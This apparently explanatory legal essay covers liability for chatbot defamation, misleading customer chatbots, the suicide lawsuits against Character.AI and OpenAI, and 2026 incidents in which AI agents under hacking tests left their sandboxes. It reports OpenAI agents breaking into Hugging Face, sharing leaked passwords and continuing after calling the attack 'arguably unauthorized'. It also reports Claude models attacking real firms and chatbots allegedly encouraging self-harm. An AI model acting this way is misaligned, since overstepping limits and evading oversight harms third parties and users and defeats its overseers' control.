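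Google argued that the content was not its own. A search engine gets some protection because it only points to other people's pages. The court replied that the overview contained statements that appeared in none of the linked sources, so Google was directly responsible for them (summary reproduced in Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). This decision goes further than the 2013 ruling, although Google would probably have lost under the older rule too, since it had received the letter. Google was contesting the decision in June (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

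Fault matters less in these cases because the claimants wanted court orders to stop the statements. A German court can order a company to stop making an unlawful statement if the company is likely to repeat it, regardless of what anyone there knew. A claimant who wants damages has to prove fault. Fault also matters if the chatbot repeats the claim after the order, because a court can fine the company for the breach only if it did too little to comply. A language model may express the same falsehood in many different ways, so it could be difficult to decide whether the company did enough.

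This kind of order suits a publisher that wants to stop a rumour before it loses readers. It would have been of limited use to Wolf River, which could not have used it to recover its lost contracts.

#### The Norwegian complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received 21 years in prison. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

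Nobody else is known to have received that answer, so a defamation claim would have been very weak. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb instead complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation, which applies in Norway as well as the EU, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and allows people to have errors corrected, even if nobody else has read them. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model.

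A regulator could order a company to correct the data without finding it at fault, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Noyb argues that a warning about possible mistakes is no substitute for accurate data.

ChatGPT's original answer about Holmen was personal data, and it was wrong, even though ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer once it could search the web. That would still be true if OpenAI replied that the model stores no file on him to correct, only numbers from which it generates a new answer each time. No decision on the complaint is known.

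### Warnings and failures to correct

OpenAI's warning that output may be wrong helped it a great deal in *Walters*. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result to the disclaimers and Riehl's disbelief. Goldman observes that there would be little point in bringing these cases if a general warning were always enough.

The defence has some merit, because a warning changes how a sensible person reads a text, and a user who ignores it bears some of the blame. But a newspaper could not escape liability by printing on every page that some of its stories may be false. AI companies also want people to rely on their products, and Tedone expects the warnings to carry less weight as people trust the answers more.

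The wording and position of a warning should matter too. Riehl had good reason to distrust ChatGPT's summary, because he had seen a message from ChatGPT that it couldn't open the document he was asking about. Wolf River's customers had to click "Show more" to see a notice that generative AI was experimental and that they should consult a professional for legal advice. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams refused to consider Google's warnings until she knew what they said and who had seen them. A warning also doesn't help people who come across the claim later, in a screenshot or a competitor's sales pitch.

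A clear complaint largely removes a company's excuse that nobody there knew about a false statement, because somebody now has the name and the false claim in writing. If the company then does nothing, that is a decision. Google says it acted quickly to fix the error about Wolf River, but PPC Land found that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim about the attorney general's lawsuit, eight months after Wolf River had sued.

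A company can truthfully answer that it can't simply delete a sentence from a language model, but it can check the output before showing it. OpenAI at one time made ChatGPT break off its answer when it was about to produce certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. This was a crude method that also blocked answers about everyone else called Brian Hood. If the company obeyed every complaint without checking it, people could also use the method to suppress true statements. A court would probably have to decide whether the company responded reasonably, as in an ordinary negligence case.

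### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". So people normally can't sue Facebook over a user's defamatory post, even if Facebook knew about it. The protection doesn't cover information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

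One argument for giving chatbot companies immunity is that a model learns to write from other people's text, an AI Overview summarises other people's pages, and neither produces anything until a user asks. Courts have given search engines immunity for the short extracts they display under each link, and a summary can look like a longer version of those extracts. A more practical argument is that a company that faces a lawsuit over every error may make its chatbot refuse to discuss anyone accused of wrongdoing, including people who are guilty.

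But the first argument looks weak in Wolf River's case. No other website had reported that the attorney general was suing the company, so Google had no other provider to point to, and the user had supplied only a search term. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote section 230, have said that it should not protect generative AI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Section 230 also doesn't generally protect a company's own statements. Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026) reproduces an opinion in which a Massachusetts court let the state pursue Meta for allegedly misleading the public about the safety of its platform.

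The argument for immunity is much stronger when the falsehood came from someone else. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a man is a thief and a chatbot quotes the report word for word, the newspaper provided the information. Immunity is less certain for a paraphrase, because American courts often deny it to a service that helped to shape the content. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, calls that exception illogical, and it fits badly with ordinary editing and summarising. A court could instead compare the chatbot's sentence with its source and withhold immunity only for the defamatory part that the chatbot added.

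The use of AI doesn't in itself rule out section 230 immunity. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft in Ireland because its MSN website carried an article falsely claiming that he was on trial for sexual misconduct. An Indian news outlet had produced the article with a chatbot. In an American court, Microsoft would have had a strong section 230 defence because the outlet had supplied the article.

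OpenAI did not rely on section 230 in *Walters*, and Google did not raise it when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. The companies may have thought they could win on easier grounds, or preferred not to risk a precedent against them. Google may still need section 230 against Wolf River, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and has customers who believed the AI Overview.

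## Holding companies to what their chatbots tell customers and users

Defamation law protects the people a chatbot talks about, so customers and users harmed by what it tells them need other claims. They have taken two approaches. The first treats the chatbot's words as the company's own statement, so a wrong answer is like a wrong notice on its website. The second treats the chatbot as a product, so a dangerous conversation is a malfunction, like a car's brakes failing.

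| | The company's own statement | A defective product |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | A misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | A defect that caused the harm |
| Is carelessness necessary? | Yes, unless the statement became part of a contract | No, under strict liability |
| Usual compensation | Money lost by relying on the statement | Damages for injury or death, sometimes with punitive damages |
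| Typical defence | The claimant should have checked | Software is not a product, or its output is protected speech |

Few claimants can choose between product liability and misrepresentation. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help a passenger who paid too much for a ticket. Misrepresentation may not help bereaved parents, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager may never have stated a false fact.

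### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary fare, then spent months asking for a partial refund. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada offered only a C$200 coupon.

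Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims of up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording was his own, but the airline's actual argument was at least as strange, because it would also let a company ignore what its telephone staff promised.

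Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving misleading information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. Customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have added up the two fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10.)

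The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers more or less inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. Judge Cason rejected similar reasoning in *Walters* a year later. But Air Canada had a much easier task than OpenAI, because it only had to state its own refund policy correctly and had already published the correct version.

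Air Canada might have won if it had prepared its case better. It also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave Rivers a copy, and it could have offered evidence of how it had tested the chatbot.

*Moffatt* binds neither other courts nor the tribunal itself. Rivers decided it on written evidence, without an oral hearing, between a passenger with no lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

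Courts elsewhere have since treated the words of a company's software as the company's own, without relying on *Moffatt*. German judges did so in rulings against xAI and Google, although those cases were about reputation and the claimants were not customers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* describes a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida. According to the lawsuit, he began using the app shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mental health soon declined severely. He became attached to a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google.

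On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism notes is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

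The line between design and expression is clear for some features. Age checks, for example, have nothing to do with what an app's characters say. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also complained of a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", which is a design choice too. But a parent who says that a character encouraged her son's despair is complaining about its words. Her lawyer can call the defect a missing filter, but the lack of a filter is a defect only because of what the character said. A court that applied Judge Conway's distinction strictly might therefore exclude the most shocking evidence in such a case, or at least struggle to explain how the jury could use it.

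### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Character Technologies had asked Judge Conway to dismiss the whole case under the First Amendment. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the company argued that courts had consistently used the amendment to dismiss claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for example, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records.

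Judge Conway replied that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that writes a chatbot's text.) She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the company could argue the point again later. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to Legal Reader.

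AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says her ruling "misses the mark", and the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. They have a point about the first part of the ruling. People read a chatbot's sentences as language, and if a government banned chatbots from criticising it, that would be censorship even if nobody had written the criticism. Users' right to receive speech covers that case, so nobody has to decide whether a program can speak.

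But a company can be liable for harm it causes with words. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. A chatbot seems closer to that station than to Osbourne, whose record was the same for every listener, because it answers someone who may have just told it what he plans to do.

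No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy that October, so people with unpaid claims may recover only part of what it owes them.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman correctly predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. He thought such early victories might give claimants false hope, or that claimants' lawyers might overrun the AI industry.

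### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged and even instructed him in self-harm, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If so, OpenAI had a kind of warning that Walters could never show it had, though perhaps only a program received it.

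Other families also sued, and at the end of January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One judge therefore handles their shared evidence and legal questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' summary of eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, so age checks and parental controls would not have prevented most of the alleged harm.

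#### Product or service

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. The argument has some basis, since ChatGPT composes a new answer for each user, as a tutor or adviser would. But unlike a tutor, ChatGPT serves hundreds of millions of people from one design. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply, because OpenAI is far better able than a customer to find a fault and spread its cost.

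The product label matters a great deal in California, where a claimant can prove a design defective in either of two ways. The claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is how the Raines put their case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Or the claimant can argue that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to justify the design. OpenAI would then have to explain, for example, why ChatGPT kept talking to someone who was planning his death. Under negligence law, the families would have to prove that a careful company would have acted differently. They have also pleaded negligence, so losing the argument about products would weaken their cases but not end them.

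The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

#### Misuse

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of it. OpenAI's terms required a parent's consent for users under 18, and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it.

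The terms of use are a poor defence to a product liability claim, because makers generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had foreseen this misuse, since it had built safeguards against it. The hundred referrals to help are better evidence of care, but they also suggest that the software detected the danger more than a hundred times and continued the conversation.

#### The position in late 2026

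The coordinated cases are still at an early stage, and none is known to have gone to trial. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the lawsuits had grown to 33, and whether ChatGPT is a product remained a central open question, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

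A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state cases, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### From a wrong fare to a death

Moffatt had almost no difficulty proving causation. The chatbot said a passenger could claim the discount later, and Moffatt bought the tickets because of that statement. If the chatbot had given the correct rule, Moffatt could presumably have asked for the discount before flying, or not flown. The loss was the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the discounted price.

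A lawsuit from October 2026 falls between that case and the suicides. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she followed the schedule and died of a seizure, then, like Moffatt, she was harmed by following a chatbot's wrong advice. OpenAI could argue that she would have cut down the medicine anyway or should have asked a doctor, but it could not argue that she chose the harm.

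OpenAI can make that argument in the suicide cases. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves a merely careless defendant of liability. California makes an exception if the defendant's carelessness caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse. The families may therefore need psychiatric evidence about people whom no expert can now examine, although those people's chatbot conversations provide an unusually full record of their last months.

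That record may help some families more than others. OpenAI says that Adam Raine's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about his faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. If the logs support this, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that he would have died without ChatGPT.

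OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) to argue that it had no duty to prevent a suicide. In that case, California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. But his parents mostly blamed the pastors for doing too little, whereas several of the families suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT made matters worse. On the morning that 23-year-old Zane Shamblin died, it allegedly answered his goodbye with a warm farewell and told him he had done well. A jury that believed this could still hold him partly responsible and reduce the damages, much as the jury in *Benavides* divided the blame between Tesla and the driver.

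Causation is even harder to prove when the victim never used the chatbot, like the mother in the federal case, because the claimant has to connect the company to another person's crime. OpenAI has disputed that connection in a victim's suit over the Florida State University shooting, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

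### Governments that don't have to prove an injury

Pennsylvania avoided the problem of causation by suing under its licensing law. On 1 May 2026 it asked a state court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a statute that lets a court issue such an order without proof that the practice injured anyone. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports that a false Pennsylvania licence number supplied by a chatbot character is a key part of the state's case.

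The statute forbids any *person* to practise without a licence. A chatbot isn't a person, so the state has to treat the character's conduct as the company's own, much as Rivers did with Air Canada's chatbot. Character Technologies could answer that its characters are fictional, and that an actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine. That would be a good answer if the character only told stories about a hospital, but it is much weaker if the character asks a user about his symptoms, offers a diagnosis and cites a licence number to support it.

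An order against one company would leave many other chatbots posing as licensed doctors. White's news organisation, Spotlight PA, tested chatbots on five other websites, and all of them gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. In some tests the reporter had to create the doctor by typing in a description, so those companies could argue that the user was responsible for the pretence.

The attorneys general of eight other states took a different approach and filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Their main claim is that the company promised safety when its products were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). People at OpenAI made those promises, so the states can prove this claim without showing that ChatGPT is a product or that its words are the company's. The states cite suicides and dangerous medical advice as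 evidence that the promises were false. But a family seeking compensation for a death still has to prove what caused it.

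## Pursuing AI companies whose agents broke into other computers

OpenAI has admitted that its AI agents broke into the computers of the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The cause of the harm is therefore not in dispute, unlike in the lawsuits over suicides, where families still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths. Federal officials, state attorneys general and a non-profit law group have since considered nearly every way to hold the company responsible for the intrusion, most of which depend on what someone at OpenAI knew.

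### What the agents did

AI companies test how well their models can hack, often with the usual safeguards switched off to reveal the models' full capabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was running such tests on models that should have had no access to the open internet. The agents got onto it anyway and looked for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The intrusion did not raise the agents' scores, since most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted.

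*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that an independent investigation by METR, a research institute, counted about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days. California's attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days, perhaps because he counts only the most intense part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026). They also got into a customer's application at another company, Modal Labs, and into some of OpenAI's own systems.

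Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI says that an alert on its own systems on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it connected them to Hugging Face the next day and then told Hugging Face. California alleges instead that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In either account, OpenAI didn't realise what its agents had done until days later.

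OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, in three incidents affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was mistakenly connected to the internet. One model recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

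The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration for an intrusion into another company during its own tests, and that Google made a similar disclosure in September.

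### Why a federal hacking charge is unlikely

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires the unauthorised access to be intentional. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Justice Department's charging rules also require prosecutors to be able to show that the defendant knew at the time what made the access unauthorised.

That rule would probably end a case against Anthropic quickly. Its staff meant Claude to break into machines, but they thought it could reach only fictional ones. OpenAI's position is worse because some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet, though nobody is known to have realised that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

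Prosecutors have used the CFAA before against the author of a program that got out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he expected, crashing many of them. He argued that he had never meant to cause damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law then required only that he intended the unauthorised access. Morris had that intent, since he designed his program to enter computers that he had no right to use. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, designed a test in which the agents were not meant to reach anyone else's computers.

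Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. He said that if an escaped agent caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. In the CFAA, however, "recklessly" applies to the damage that follows an *intentional* unauthorised access. A prosecutor who could prove only that OpenAI ran its tests recklessly would still lack proof of intentional access, which the offence also requires.

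Other former officials are more doubtful. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, another former department official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that runs it.

FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the FBI should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He didn't want to punish anyone who had lawfully built something that a criminal later altered. Neither description fits OpenAI, whose agents broke into other computers without a criminal's help. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone connected with it who broke criminal law. The FBI had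 announced no investigation of the intrusions by late September, and no federal charge over them is known.

### Whether repetition amounts to knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into somebody's computers could claim not to have known that this was possible. After a third or fourth case, he said, no company can claim that.

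This argument works better for future intrusions than for the ones already disclosed. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January 2026, and it stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. So its staff had almost no chance to learn from OpenAI's experience. OpenAI did have warnings of its own, which Axios and OpenAI's account describe:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
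| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | The security team opens an investigation after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 7 or 8 July | The tests resume |
| 10 July | An agent finds leaked Hugging Face passwords and shares them with other agents |

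OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communications meant. If so, the people who restarted the tests knew less than some of their colleagues. An American court might still combine the employees' knowledge and attribute it to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. But other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty mind by combining what innocent employees separately knew, and even the combined knowledge of OpenAI's staff may have amounted only to recklessness, which is not enough under the CFAA.

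OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. It says it discovered this only while investigating the intrusion, so the finding is better evidence of why the agents behaved as they did than of what anyone wanted.

Anthropic's first review found an intrusion in about one test run in 23,500. Someone starting a single run could reasonably expect no intrusion, but a company that starts hundreds of thousands without fixing the environment can be almost certain that a few will lead to one. Criminal law usually counts practical certainty as knowledge, but courts have not generally applied that rule to statistical certainty. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost certain that a worker will eventually be killed, yet nobody says it knowingly killed him. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if a company had seen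 a fault cause an intrusion, left it in place and run the test again.

### If the agents had been employees

At a Senate hearing in the week of the first lawsuit, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on OpenAI's intrusion, they "would read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession.

OpenAI published a passage in which an agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. If an employee had written that, prosecutors would have strong evidence of intent, and they could probably attribute that intent to the company under the ordinary American rule of corporate liability.

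But the substitution adds a human being with a guilty mind, which the real case lacks. An agent's written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Claude repeatedly wrote that it believed the real companies it attacked were part of the simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that belief as the reason for the attacks. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to Claude's "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. Because that term describes the software's behaviour, a court could not use it to convict Anthropic of recklessness without finding that a person was also reckless.

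Ohm's comparison is more persuasive as a criticism of the law. At present, a company that gives a job to agents rather than employees reduces its risk of prosecution even if the agents do the same harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, instead compared the company to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, in comments to Tucker. This comparison suits a civil claim well, because the keeper of a dangerous animal normally has to pay for the harm it does. But a prosecutor would have to charge the owner with carelessness about the cage, and the CFAA contains no such offence.

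### The LASST lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. The suit relies on California's hacking law, the CDAFA, which also covers anyone who knowingly *causes* access without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems.

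The word "causes" may help LASST more than it helped Amazon against Perplexity. In that case, the Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the person who accessed Amazon's computers, but no customer asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face. A California court also doesn't have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute.

LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' safeguards and set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It also alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The late May sighting is probably LASST's best evidence. The 27 June alert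 is less useful than it may seem, because staff who looked at it and wrongly decided that the test could continue misjudged the danger but did not avoid learning about it.

#### Suing over someone else's computers

LASST faces another obstacle because the agents did not break into its computers, and only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under the CDAFA. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and cited the alleged CDAFA violation as the unlawful practice. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. To show such a loss, LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the intrusion.

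California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that staff time can count if an organisation diverts it to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The doctors' association had spent 200 hours or more advising members about one insurer's policy. OpenAI can reply that LASST spent much less time, and that it warns people about the dangers of AI anyway.

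LASST is not seeking damages, but an order forbidding OpenAI to *knowingly* access other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. That order might change very little, because OpenAI would presumably say it hadn't known about the next intrusion either. LASST has also asked for an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this second order would push the industry to change how it develops agents, but the judge would probably need to specify the precautions for it to have that effect. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit", and no ruling on it is known.

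#### The missing victims

Whitmer has acknowledged that Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. He said LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was doing nothing, for "structural reasons" that he didn't explain. There is no known lawsuit by Hugging Face or any other victim of the 2026 intrusions.

Hugging Face could bring some of these claims more easily than LASST. It owns the computers, and it had to rebuild some of them, replace passwords and hire outside investigators, which should count as loss under both hacking laws. It could also claim negligence, which would avoid the argument about knowledge. But California courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, so it might have to show that the agents had damaged its property. In a lawsuit, OpenAI would demand records of Hugging Face's security weaknesses, and a company that hosts AI models may not want to fight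 one of the largest AI developers. Victims that lost very little, possibly including some of Anthropic's, have even less reason to sue.

### What section 1714.46 removes

LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

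The section takes away one argument and leaves most of the others:

| What the company might argue | Still available? |
|---|---|
| The AI acted on its own, so we are not responsible | No |
| The AI did not cause this harm | Yes |
| Nobody could have foreseen the harm | Yes, where foreseeability matters |
| We took every reasonable precaution | Yes, against a negligence claim |
| Nobody here knew about the access | Yes, where the claim requires knowledge |
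| Someone else was partly to blame | Yes |

If the delivery driver burned by the banned solvent sued in California, the paint company could no longer defend itself by saying that its agent had chosen the product. The driver would still have to prove that the company was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly, section 1714.46 wouldn't help him.

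The fifth row of the table matters most to OpenAI. A company that says nobody knew about the access is denying part of the claimant's case, which the claimant must still prove under the section. In practice, this sounds very similar to arguing that the agents acted on their own, because that is the best explanation for nobody knowing. A judge may have to let OpenAI tell the jury how the agents behaved but forbid it to say that their autonomy excuses the company.

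The section also covers only harm to the claimant. That fits a lawsuit by Hugging Face, but LASST would have to argue that OpenAI's agents harmed it by creating work for its staff. A prosecutor could not use the section because it deals with civil liability. It seems most valuable against a company whose best defense is that its software was responsible for its own actions, as Air Canada in effect argued about its chatbot.

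### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on 16 November. His allegations remain unproved. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. That figure is hard to interpret without a definition, since losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it broke into anyone's computers.

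Bonta makes two claims, and neither requires him to prove that OpenAI intended an intrusion.

#### Unfair competition

Bonta relies on the same law as LASST but, as attorney general, doesn't need to have been injured himself. Much of his case concerns what OpenAI told people. The company had promised robust monitoring and secure test environments, and Bonta alleges that it did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that one of these policies was the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities.

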